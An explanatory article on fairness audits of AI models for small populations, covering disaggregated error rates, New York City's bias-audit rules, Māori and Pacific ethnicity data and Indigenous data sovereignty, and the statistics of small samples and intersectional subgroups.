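# Fairness Evaluation for Small Populations and Indigenous Data Sovereignty

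## What a bias audit measures and what makes a population small

A bias audit tests whether a model's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors run these tests on systems that screen job applicants, flag hospital patients for extra care, match faces or transcribe speech, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group. The central step is to report the model's performance separately for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) named this step "disaggregated evaluation" in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*.

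A bias audit needs a reasonable number of test cases from every group it compares, but there are often only a few from Indigenous peoples and small migrant communities. An outside auditor could try to collect more, but many Indigenous peoples claim authority over data about themselves, and the auditor may have no right to gather or keep it. Researchers and officials have argued at length about both the shortage of data and the authority over it in several places, including New Zealand, where Māori are the Indigenous people.

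### An audit step by step

A hypothetical model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The hospital offers home visits to every patient whose risk score reaches a threshold. An auditor has the records of 1,000 past patients, including each patient's score and whether they returned. She divides the records into a larger group of 970 patients and a smaller group of 30, then counts four kinds of case in each.

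| | Returned, flagged | Returned, missed | Did not return, flagged | Did not return, not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 150 | 50 | 77 | 693 | 970 |
| Smaller group | 6 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 30 |

From these counts she computes a rate for each group and compares the two. There are several rates to choose from.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. It is 227/970, or 23.4%, in the larger group and 7/30, or 23.3%, in the smaller. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The smaller group's ratio is 23.3/23.4, or just under 1.00, which indicates almost no disparity on this measure.

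The false negative rate is the number of returning patients the model missed, divided by all who returned. It is 50/200, or 25%, in the larger group and 4/10, or 40%, in the smaller. The false positive rate is the number of flagged patients who did not return, divided by all who did not return. It is 77/770, or 10%, in the larger group and 1/20, or 5%, in the smaller. The model misses returning patients in the smaller group more often, although it flags both groups for home visits at the same rate. This is because a third of the smaller group returned to hospital, compared with about a fifth of the larger, so an equal share of visits leaves more of the smaller group's need unmet.

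Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A model is calibrated for a group if, among the members who receive a score *s*, the outcome occurs with frequency *s*:

P(outcome | score = *s*, group) = *s*

Auditors usually check ranges of scores because few cases share any exact score. Suppose the flagged patients in both groups had an average score of 0.66. In the larger group, 150 of the 227 flagged patients returned (66%), as predicted. In the smaller group, 6 of 7 returned (86%), so their scores were too low.

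These measures can conflict even when the data are plentiful. If engineers adjusted the model until both groups had a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would flag on average 9.5 of the 30 patients in the smaller group, or 31.7%. The larger group's impact ratio would then fall to 0.74. This follows from the arithmetic. A group's selection rate is

(1 − false negative rate) × (share who return) + (false positive rate) × (share who do not)

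If the error rates are equal but the shares differ, the selection rates must also differ, unless the model's flags carry no information. An auditor who picks a measure therefore also decides which harm counts. The invented model follows a hospital example in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), which treats a low selection rate and a high false negative rate as separate ways of denying a group its share of care. For speech recognition, where nobody is selected, the paper uses the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken.

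A rate may be calculated from far fewer people than the group contains. The 40% above is based on ten people, so one fewer missed patient would have made it 30%. The rate is also subject to sampling error, the chance variation between one set of cases and the next. If none of the 30 had returned to hospital, the smaller group would have had no false negative rate, because the formula would divide by zero.

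Large test sets have the same problem once an auditor divides them finely. Herlihy and colleagues worked with 5,000 records of diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the records by sex, age band and ethnicity produced 32 subgroups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Herlihy and colleagues report that evaluators tend to leave such groups out or merge them with other small groups under a label such as "other", so a harm specific to one of them goes unnoticed.

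### A bias audit required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate: selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The rule does not require error rates, which would be hard to obtain because an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. It also sets no minimum impact ratio.

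The notice includes a worked example. Of 119 applicants in the category "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander", the tool selects 52, or 44%. White applicants have the highest selection rate, 52%, so the impact ratio is 0.85. The category "Native American or Alaska Native" also has a ratio of 0.85, with 18 of 41 applicants selected. Those 41 people are 1.6% of the applicants in the table, and the rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category below 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate. Readers could then calculate the missing ratio themselves, but the audit would not have to include it.

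A very small group can also distort every other group's ratio if the auditor includes it. In the notice's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and three of four Pacific Islander men score above the median. Their 75% rate ties with that of Hispanic men for the highest in the table. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group would have become the benchmark at 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in how the tool treated them.

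### Māori, Pacific peoples and Te Tiriti o Waitangi

Māori settled Aotearoa (New Zealand) centuries before Europeans arrived. In June 2025 they numbered an estimated 932,300, or 17.5% of the population, according to Stats NZ, the national statistics office (Waatea News, *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark*, 2026). Stats NZ expects the share to reach 20% by 2048 (1News, *Māori ethnic population nears million*, 2025). An iwi is a Māori tribal nation whose members trace descent from common ancestors. Iwi differ greatly in size, and many hold land, run services and negotiate with the government in their own name, so "Māori" in a table of results covers many distinct political communities.

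"Pacific peoples" is the usual New Zealand term for residents who identify with the island nations and territories of the Pacific, such as Samoa, Tonga, the Cook Islands, Niue, Fiji, Tokelau and Tuvalu. Many families migrated in the decades after the Second World War, and many of their descendants were born in New Zealand. The communities have their own languages and histories, and range in size from large (Samoan) to very small (Tokelauan). Pacific peoples are Indigenous to their islands of origin but not to New Zealand, so their standing differs from that of Māori in arguments about the state's obligations.

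Many of those arguments begin from Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the agreement that Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed in 1840. *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) summarises its three articles. Article 1 establishes the Crown's authority over its subjects through *kāwanatanga*, loosely "governance". Article 2 recognises the authority the chiefs already had and their continuing control of their *taonga*, or treasured possessions. Article 3 promises individuals the rights of citizens and equality under the law. The Māori and English texts differ, above all on whether the chiefs gave up sovereignty, which people still dispute. The Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975 led to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims that the Crown has breached the agreement.

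### Three meanings of "small"

A population can be small because it has few members, because few of them are in the test set, or because little of the training data comes from them. Too little training data tends to make a model work worse for a group, and too little test data makes it harder to find out whether it does.

A group's size in a test set depends on who drew the sample and from where. A random sample of 1,000 New Zealand residents would include about 175 Māori, while a sample of the same size drawn from the whole world would most likely include none. An evaluator who set out to recruit 500 Māori could have a test set in which they were not a small group. A large population can also be a small group in a dataset. Hispanic women over 80 number in the hundreds of thousands in the United States, but the diabetes data had six.

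Training data is harder to inspect, because the developers of leading commercial models seldom publish theirs. Open collections give some idea of what text is available on the web. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, gathered text in 193 language varieties from two large web archives and counted the words in each. English has about 2.9 trillion words and Māori about 87 million, or one word of Māori for every 33,000 of English. Samoan has 37 million and Fijian 7 million. Tongan, Niuean, Tokelauan and Tuvaluan are not listed. The text available in small languages may also be narrow in range, since Burchell and colleagues found that the smaller collections lean towards Wikipedia and religious texts.

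The number of people explains only part of this. Icelandic has 1.5 billion words, nearly 18 times as many as Māori, although Iceland's population is less than half the size of New Zealand's Māori population. Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, has 43 million words. That is half the Māori total, so Yoruba speakers are a smaller population than Māori when measured by web text.

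Word counts are an imperfect guide to how well a training set represents a people. Most Māori write mainly in English, and their writing is included in the English total without being identified as theirs. Word counts are also irrelevant to face recognition and hospital models, which learn from photographs and patient records. But they do show a clear shortage for a language model expected to work in Māori, because this kind of global training data contains almost no Māori text. This shortage exists even though Māori are a large minority in New Zealand, with enough people to fill any test set an evaluator might reasonably want.

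Some Pacific communities are small in all of these senses. Niue and Tokelau each have fewer than 3,000 residents, and although more of their people live in New Zealand than on the islands, a random sample of 1,000 New Zealanders would contain only a handful of Tokelauans, if any. Their languages are missing from the web collection. An auditor who reports one figure for all Pacific peoples gets a larger sample, but most of it will come from the larger communities, so a model could fail Tokelauans and still pass the audit, with the failure barely changing the result.

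### Too little data, and a dispute over whose it is

More data can ease a shortage of test cases, but the burden of collecting it depends on a community's size. A test with 500 participants would enrol about one in 1,900 Māori, but one in three people in an island community of 1,500. A table of the island's results by age and sex could then identify individuals to anyone who knew the place. The first of two problems in fairness evaluation for such groups is that there is often too little data to measure whether a model harms them, and the smallest communities are the least able to provide more.

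The other problem is a dispute over who may hold and use the data. *Mana Raraunga*, a public guide from New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, states that Te Tiriti guarantees Māori rights to data that relates to Māori. As Brown and colleagues set out the argument, Article 2 protects taonga, and information about Māori people, language and environments is a taonga, so the Crown has a duty to protect Māori rights in it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the wider claim that data about an Indigenous people is subject to that people's laws and governance. If this claim holds, a file of Māori patient records labelled for an audit falls under Māori authority, however good the auditor's purpose, and an auditor who wants 300 more records has to ask people who may refuse.

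Refusing to share data also has a drawback. Brown and colleagues observe that developers generally ignore Indigenous voices when they build algorithms but readily apply the results to Indigenous populations. A hospital can run its model on Māori patients even if nobody has enough Māori records to test it, and the model's errors are then harder to prove.

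## Who is counted as Māori, Pacific or Indigenous in the data

The hospital auditor in the example above sorted 1,000 patients into two groups by the ethnicity in their records. Those records can be wrong. A clerk may have guessed a patient's ethnicity, the form may have allowed only one answer when the patient had three, or an analyst may have moved the patient to another category to make a table's totals match. Any of these mistakes would change the error rates she reports.

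### Ethnicity, descent and tribal membership

Official statistics in New Zealand define ethnicity as the group or groups that people identify with or feel they belong to. The Ministry of Health's *Ethnicity Data Protocols* (2017), which set the rules for recording ethnicity in the health system, distinguish it from race, ancestry, nationality and citizenship. People can have several ethnicities, and these can change over time.

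Descent means ancestry, so someone with a Māori great-grandmother has Māori descent whether or not they think of themselves as Māori. The census has separate questions on descent and ethnicity. In 2023, about 978,000 people reported Māori descent, and about 887,000 gave Māori as an ethnicity.

Membership of an iwi depends on *whakapapa* (genealogy) and the iwi's own rules. The health protocols do not require staff to record iwi membership. If a patient answers the ethnicity question with the name of an iwi, staff code the answer as "Māori". An auditor therefore cannot get an error rate for one iwi from standard health data, even if many of its members are patients.

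The United States similarly distinguishes enrolment in a tribe, which the tribe decides, from the race a person marks on a form. In the 2020 census, 3.7 million people, or 1.1% of the population, gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race. The total is 9.7 million, or 2.9%, if it includes people who also gave another race. The audit categories in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York follow the narrower approach. An applicant who is Native American and white goes under "Two or More Races", and one who is Native American and Hispanic goes under "Hispanic or Latino".

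### Who gives the answer

The health protocols require patients to identify their own ethnicity, and forbid staff to guess it or limit how many ethnicities they give. VHIN's *Ethnicity and the IDI*, a guide to the government database that links individuals' records across agencies, warns that staff sometimes fill in the answer anyway, especially in emergency admissions and after a death. Parents often answer for children. People may also answer differently in different settings, for instance if they expect an agency to discriminate against them.

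Some datasets have no ethnicity field, including those from the New Zealand supermarkets that tested face recognition. Researchers sometimes use software to guess the missing ethnicities. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) notes that many large image collections have no group labels, so a researcher may train a separate model to guess them. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) uses guesses based on names and addresses. It keeps the probability of each group rather than assigning each person to the most likely one, so someone might count as 0.7 of a member of one group and 0.3 of another. This retains more information, but the probabilities are still guesses. Names and addresses would reveal little about the many Māori who have English surnames and live in mixed suburbs.

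### Prioritised ethnicity

More than 15% of New Zealanders gave more than one ethnicity in the 2023 census, according to VHIN. An analyst who wants each person to appear only once has to choose one of their answers. The health system usually does this with "prioritised ethnicity", which assigns each person to the first of these groups that they reported: Māori, Pacific peoples, Asian, Middle Eastern/Latin American/African, Other, European. A woman who answers Samoan, Māori and European counts as Māori.

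The Ministry of Health explains that the order stops the large New Zealand European group from swamping groups that are small or important to policy. It also acknowledges that the method biases the statistics by over-representing some groups at the expense of others.

Prioritisation keeps the Māori count complete but removes from the Pacific count everyone who is also Māori. PMN News' *Pacific-Māori marriages lead new identity wave* gives a Ministry for Pacific Peoples estimate of around 90,000 such people, about a fifth of the 443,000 who gave a Pacific ethnicity in the 2023 census. Suppose a test set has 100 Pacific people, 20 of whom are also Māori, and a model's error rate is 30% for those 20 and 10% for the other 80. The Pacific error rate is 14%, but prioritisation would lower the reported rate to 10%.

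The main alternative is "total response", which counts people in every group they name. The groups then overlap, so a comparison of Māori with Pacific peoples includes some people on both sides, and the group totals add up to more than the population. This makes it harder to divide a health budget, which is one reason the Ministry has kept prioritisation. But VHIN points out that the national statistical standard recommends multiple-response measures and says that prioritisation should stop. The budget problem doesn't arise in an audit, and total response gives a more accurate Pacific error rate. Comparing Māori with all non-Māori gives the same result under both methods.

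### Māori missing from health records

The National Health Index gives every patient in New Zealand a unique number and stores their ethnicity. Researchers compared it with the 2018 census for 3.5 million people enrolled in primary care, using only those who had answered the census ethnicity question themselves. Of the 491,928 people recorded as Māori in the census, the index listed 386,976 as Māori and missed 104,952, or 21%. It also listed 27,870 people as Māori who were not recorded as Māori in the census, so the net undercount was 15.7%. The two sources matched for 99.1% of people not recorded as Māori in the census.

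The undercount was below 5% for children under five and above 20% for men in most age groups between 20 and 59. The true undercount could be higher or lower, because the researchers could link only 64% of enrolled Māori to a census record, compared with 80% of others. An earlier comparison using the 2013 census found a 21% undercount, so the records appear to have improved.

*Towards Effective Māori Health Monitoring* (McLeod, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) reports that national health records still systematically undercount Māori. Prison data missed around 405 Māori because the Department of Corrections was not following the national recording protocols (Te Ao Māori News, *Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori*, 2025). In October 2025, 85% of Māori and 94% of the whole population were enrolled in primary care, according to *Enrolment with a general practice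 and primary health organisation*, a public health service page. The shortfall includes both Māori who are not enrolled and Māori enrolled under another ethnicity, and the table does not separate the two groups.

One explanation for the undercount is that Māori choose not to identify as Māori in health settings. McLeod and colleagues disagree that this is a major cause. They cite audits in which staff follow the protocols to ask patients their ethnicity again, then compare the answers with the clinic's existing records. These audits consistently find that the records substantially undercount Māori. If reluctance were the main cause, patients should again not identify as Māori when asked in the same clinic. The evidence therefore favours poor recording, though it does not rule out reluctance among some patients.

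Population totals are another source of error. *Selective under-representation of Pacific peoples in population estimates for health indicator measurements* compared two totals that analysts use to calculate health rates, one from population projections and one from counts of people who use health services. In South Auckland, Pacific people did better than other ethnic groups with one total and worse with the other.

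Researchers detect these errors by checking other records against the census, but the government plans to build future censuses mainly from administrative records. McLeod and colleagues object that these administrative records undercount Māori. Stats NZ intends to run an annual survey as an independent check on ethnicity data (PMN News, *Stats NZ admits data gaps in Pacific communities*). The survey will include few people from the smallest communities unless Stats NZ deliberately recruits more of them.

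### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Suppose a model has a 20% error rate for 1,000 Māori and a 10% error rate for 4,000 other people. The true gap is 10 percentage points. Now suppose the records list 200 of the Māori as non-Māori and 200 of the others as Māori, and that these 400 people are typical of their true groups.

The recorded Māori group has 800 Māori, with 160 errors, and 200 others, with 20 errors. Its error rate is 180/1,000, or 18%. The recorded non-Māori group has 3,800 non-Māori, with 380 errors, and 200 Māori, with 40 errors, so its rate is 420/4,000, or 10.5%. The measured gap is 7.5 points. In general, when mislabelled people are typical of their true groups,

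measured gap = true gap × (Māori share of the recorded Māori group − Māori share of the recorded non-Māori group)

Here the shares are 80% and 5%, a difference of 75 points, so the audit finds three-quarters of the true gap. In the linked health records the shares were 93.3% and 3.4%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.0. If people were missed at random, an undercount of that size would not hide a large disparity.

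But the index misses young men more often than children, so its errors are not random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that when labelling mistakes are related to the outcome, a measured gap can be too large or too small. The table below keeps the true rates at 20% and 10% and varies only how often the model errs on the 200 Māori the records miss.

| Error rate among the 200 missed Māori | Recorded Māori | Recorded non-Māori | Measured gap |
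|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 12.5 points |
| 20% | 18.0% | 10.5% | 7.5 points |
| 40% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 points |

The problem in the last row is plausible in health care. Patients whose details staff record badly may also have sparse medical histories, which give a model less information. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same labelling mistakes. The auditor would need to ask at least some patients for their ethnicity again.

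### Merging small groups

Even when people are labelled correctly, some groups may be too small to report, so analysts usually merge them. New Zealand's ethnicity classification has 180 categories at its most detailed level and six at its broadest, where Samoans, Tongans and Tokelauans are all "Pacific". VHIN notes that the main ethnicity table in the government's linked database has only the six broad groups, so an auditor who wants a Samoan error rate has to find more detailed ethnicity data elsewhere.

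Merging groups may produce the only usable figure. Among stroke survivors in Auckland, 36% of Pacific participants reported bladder problems five years later, compared with 27% of all participants. Only 30 participants were Pacific, too few to establish a difference, and splitting them by island would have made the groups even smaller. Merging also protects privacy, and it makes sense when the groups probably share the cause of an error, such as clinics that are hard to reach.

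An "Other" category is harder to defend because its members may have nothing in common except their small numbers. A developer cannot tell from a high error rate in that category which groups are affected. The Ministry of Health recommends using the six broad groups rather than anything coarser, unless they are too small to analyse or reporting them would identify people. Analysts can store the detailed answers and merge them only for publication, so that the groups can be separated later.

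### Leaving small groups out

Auditors in New York City have regularly used the 2% rule for small categories. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 13 distinct audit reports, in which 20% of the impact ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that auditors frequently left out the ratios for American Indian or Alaska Native and Pacific Islander applicants under the 2% rule. The city's AI hiring law was still in force in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

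The problem with a percentage threshold is that the number of people a group needs depends on the size of the whole sample. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* gives selection rates from a 2025 audit of a hiring assessment. It covers 157,198 applicants of known race or ethnicity, so the 2% threshold is 3,144 people. The summary marks the impact ratio "N/A" for 398 Native Americans, 378 Pacific Islanders and 2,440 people of two or more races. In the city's "culture fit" example, the whole sample is only 168 people, so a category of four is large enough to require a ratio.

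Dividing the published rates gives the missing ratios of 0.99 for Native Americans, 0.92 for Pacific Islanders and 0.89 for people of two or more races. A selection rate based on about 400 people has a confidence interval of roughly plus or minus five percentage points, which is precise enough to be informative. The missing ratios are mostly reassuring, but leaving them out would also have hidden a bad result.

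The same audit also gives a reason to exclude small groups. Its highest selection rate by race and sex was 64.5%, for 138 Native American women. With a group that small, the rate could easily be eight points too high, yet using it as the benchmark would have lowered the ratio for Hispanic men from 0.92 to 0.83. An auditor could avoid this by reporting a small group's ratio without using its rate as the benchmark.

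Missing answers can matter more than the 2% rule. The pymetrics audit had 317,513 applicants of unknown race or ethnicity, about twice as many as it could classify. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such people could move a group's selection rate if all of them belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The city's first worked example has 250 people of unknown sex or race, so the selection rate for its 41 Native American applicants could be from 6% to 92%. The range for the 797 white applicants is 39% to 63%. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. Across the audits they studied, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in such extreme cases, but only 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

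### Hiding or blurring small counts

Agencies also withhold small counts so that nobody can identify a person from a table. The simplest protection is to replace low numbers with a symbol such as "<3", but readers can sometimes work out the original number. A 2026 table of health staff in Auckland lists four Niueans in one column, "<3" in the next and five in total, so the hidden number must be one. The table omits Tokelauans and Fijians because there were fewer than three of each.

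Adding noise is harder to reverse. Stats NZ randomly rounds counts from its linked database to a multiple of three, so the undercount figures above are all multiples of three. A count of 10 becomes 9 two times out of three and 12 otherwise. Rounding barely affects rates for a large group but can badly distort them for a small one. In the hospital example, the smaller group's false negative rate of 4 in 10 could become 25%, 33%, 50% or 67%, while the larger group's 25% would stay between 24% and 26%.

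The US Census Bureau also added random noise to its 2020 tables, and the proportional effect is largest in small places, including many reservations. If an auditor calculates the rate from the true counts in the original records, readers who have only the published table cannot check it.

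## What a small sample can and cannot show

Even when the labels are correct, chance affects the measured error rate. In the hospital example, the smaller group's 40% false negative rate came from ten patients, and the same model might have produced 20% or 60% on another ten. The auditor needs to know how far her figure could be from the true rate, meaning the rate the model would have over an unlimited number of similar patients.

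### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true rate across many samples of the same size. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The model missed 40% of the 10 patients in the smaller group, so the standard error of that miss rate is √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or 15.5 percentage points. For the larger group, where the model missed 25% of 200 patients, the standard error is 3.1 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an auditor needs four times as many cases to halve it.

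A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. It runs from 10% to 70% for the smaller group and from 19% to 31% for the larger. The standard error of the gap between two groups is

standard error of the gap = √(standard error₁² + standard error₂²)

The standard error here is 15.8 points, so the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from −16 to +46 points. The model may miss a much larger share of returning patients in the smaller group than in the larger group, or it may miss a smaller share.

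The textbook confidence interval is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, even on a ten-question test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails.

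Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the measured one. It gives 17% to 69% for the smaller group, and 0% to 28% for a test with no errors in ten cases. A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which is a stated assumption about which rates are plausible, and updates it with the data.

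### How many people it takes to find a gap

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. It depends on the size of the gap, the number of cases and the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept when there is no gap, usually 5%. To tell error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart with 80% power, she needs approximately

*n* per group = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

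where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For error rates of 5% and 10%, the top of the fraction is 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so she needs about 435 people per group. With 50 per group the power is only about 15%, and she would usually miss the doubled error rate. Larger gaps are much easier to find: 62 people per group are enough to tell 10% from 30%.

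Extra data from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even if the auditor knew that the larger group's error rate was exactly 5%, she would still need about 185 people from the smaller group to detect an error rate of 10% among them.

These numbers count only the people in the denominator of the rate. For the false negative rate, those are the patients who returned to hospital, a third of the smaller group. To get 435 of them, she would need 1,305 patients in total, or 87% of an island community of 1,500.

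It takes even more data to measure a gap precisely. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated a model that correctly identified 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. The smaller group made up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group were positive cases. To have a 95% chance of measuring the five-point gap to within one point, an auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled records, of which only 4% would be positive cases from the smaller group.

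### When a test finds no errors

A small test of an accurate model may find no errors, which still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true rate is π, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any error rate above the limit would produce an error-free test of *n* cases less than 5% of the time. For a small error rate π, the natural logarithm of 1 − π is close to −π, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the "rule of three".

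| Cases with no errors | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for early trials of medical treatments and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. They also use the formula in reverse to calculate how large a study must be. An auditor needs 59 error-free cases to rule out an error rate of 5% and 299 to rule out 1%. The same arithmetic applies to any face recognition test, including the test of New Zealand's Identity Check service.

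The upper limit is not an estimate of the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would most likely make no errors in 30 cases, but the upper limit would still be about 10%.

### Gaps that come from noise

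Small samples can also produce gaps that do not exist. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in every group. An auditor tests 50 people from a small group and so many from a large group that its measured rate is almost exactly 10%. The average size of the gap she measures, ignoring its direction, is about

√(2/π) × √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 0.80 × 4.2 points = 3.4 points

The true gap is zero, but chance errors in either direction count as a gap, so they do not cancel out. In nearly a quarter of such audits, the small group's measured error rate would be 4% or lower, or 16% or higher.

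The largest gap produced by chance tends to grow with the number of groups compared. If ten groups of 50 people each all had a true rate of 10%, the largest gap between a group's measured rate and 10% would average about 8 percentage points, and the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 13. An auditor who reports only the worst group will often be reporting one that looks worst by chance.

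Impact ratios have the same problem because the auditor divides by the highest rate. If two groups of 50 both have a true selection rate of 50%, the measured impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, will average about 0.86. In roughly a quarter of audits it would fall below 0.8, the threshold below which the US "four-fifths rule" treats a disparity as a possible sign of discrimination.

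Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups. All six overstated the differences in simulations. For the variance between groups, the excess has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An auditor can therefore estimate the second term and subtract it. Lum and colleagues tried a version of this correction on a model that used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, and the oldest age group 0.1%. Before the correction, the share of high earners the model identified appeared to vary substantially by race and by age. After it, the intervals for both included zero, so the apparent differences could have been noise, although this does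 not prove that the model worked equally well for everyone.

A small sample of real data can mislead an auditor badly, even with only two groups. Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 labelled cases from four datasets often used in fairness research, and compared the gap between groups in each sample with the gap in the full test set. Many estimates were two, three or more times the full-data gap. A relatively large share had the wrong sign, so an auditor would have named the wrong group as disadvantaged.

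### Rates that are undefined or distorted

Some measures can be undefined in very small groups. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) counted every way that *n* cases can fall into the four cells of a group's audit table. For ten cases there are 286 ways, and in 11 of them nobody had the outcome, so the false negative rate is undefined. Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is always defined because its denominator is the whole group.

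The chance of an undefined rate depends on how common the outcome is, so it cannot be worked out from the count of tables alone. If 5% of people have the outcome, a group of 30 has a 21% chance of containing nobody who does, which leaves the false negative rate undefined. Some software might then record the rate as 0%, which would look like a perfect result. If the true rate were 25%, the recorded rates would average about 20% across many such groups, making the model look better for small groups than it is.

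Rates also move in large steps when a group is small. A group of ten can have an accuracy of 80% or 90% but nothing in between, so it may be unable to match a larger group's 85%. Briscoe and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from larger groups and compared the results with the whole-group figures. They found marked distortion below about 50 cases and very little by about 100. But 100 cases can still be too few to detect a gap, since telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes more than 400.

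### Thousands of intersecting groups

Three characteristics split the diabetes records into 32 subgroups, and the number rises very quickly as auditors add more. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

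A test set of 10,000 people would have fewer than four in each group on average. Testing every group at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 130 false alarms if the model treated them all equally. The auditor could guard against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, but she would then need about 1,450 people per group, instead of 435, to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

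Another response is to give small groups less weight. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups, which are often the ones with a history of discrimination. If the largest acceptable weighted gap is one percentage point, a model can never fail the test for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it is wrong about every member.

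Weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points and the model passes. If the developer collects more data from the group until it is 20% of the total, and both accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap becomes 14 points and the model fails.

### Size-adaptive testing

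In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) keep the same standard for every group but change the statistical method, including the one for selection rates, according to the amount of data.

1. Count the people selected and not selected, both inside the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the gap in selection rates and its textbook confidence interval.
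3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian method. Add one to each count as a neutral prior, then have a computer generate many sets of true rates that are plausible given the totals. Calculate the gap for each set and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.
4. Report the estimated gap and the interval. Conclude that there is a disparity only if the interval excludes zero.

In the hospital example, the model flagged seven of the 30 patients in the smaller group for home visits, so the auditor would use the Bayesian method. The measured selection rates are almost identical, but the interval for the gap runs from roughly −12 to +18 percentage points. The impact ratio of nearly 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that the model selects the two groups equally.

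The method used to calculate the interval matters most for the smallest groups. In a census dataset, Ferrara and colleagues examined a group of two girls. The textbook interval put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too precise for two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For a group of 1,522, the two methods gave nearly the same interval.

With so few people, the prior strongly affects the result. Priors that used information from the training data produced much narrower intervals for the two girls, and one of these intervals ended at only +1.4 points. An auditor who uses such a prior should report how much it changes the result. The same caution applies to partial pooling, which combines a small group's data with data from other groups.

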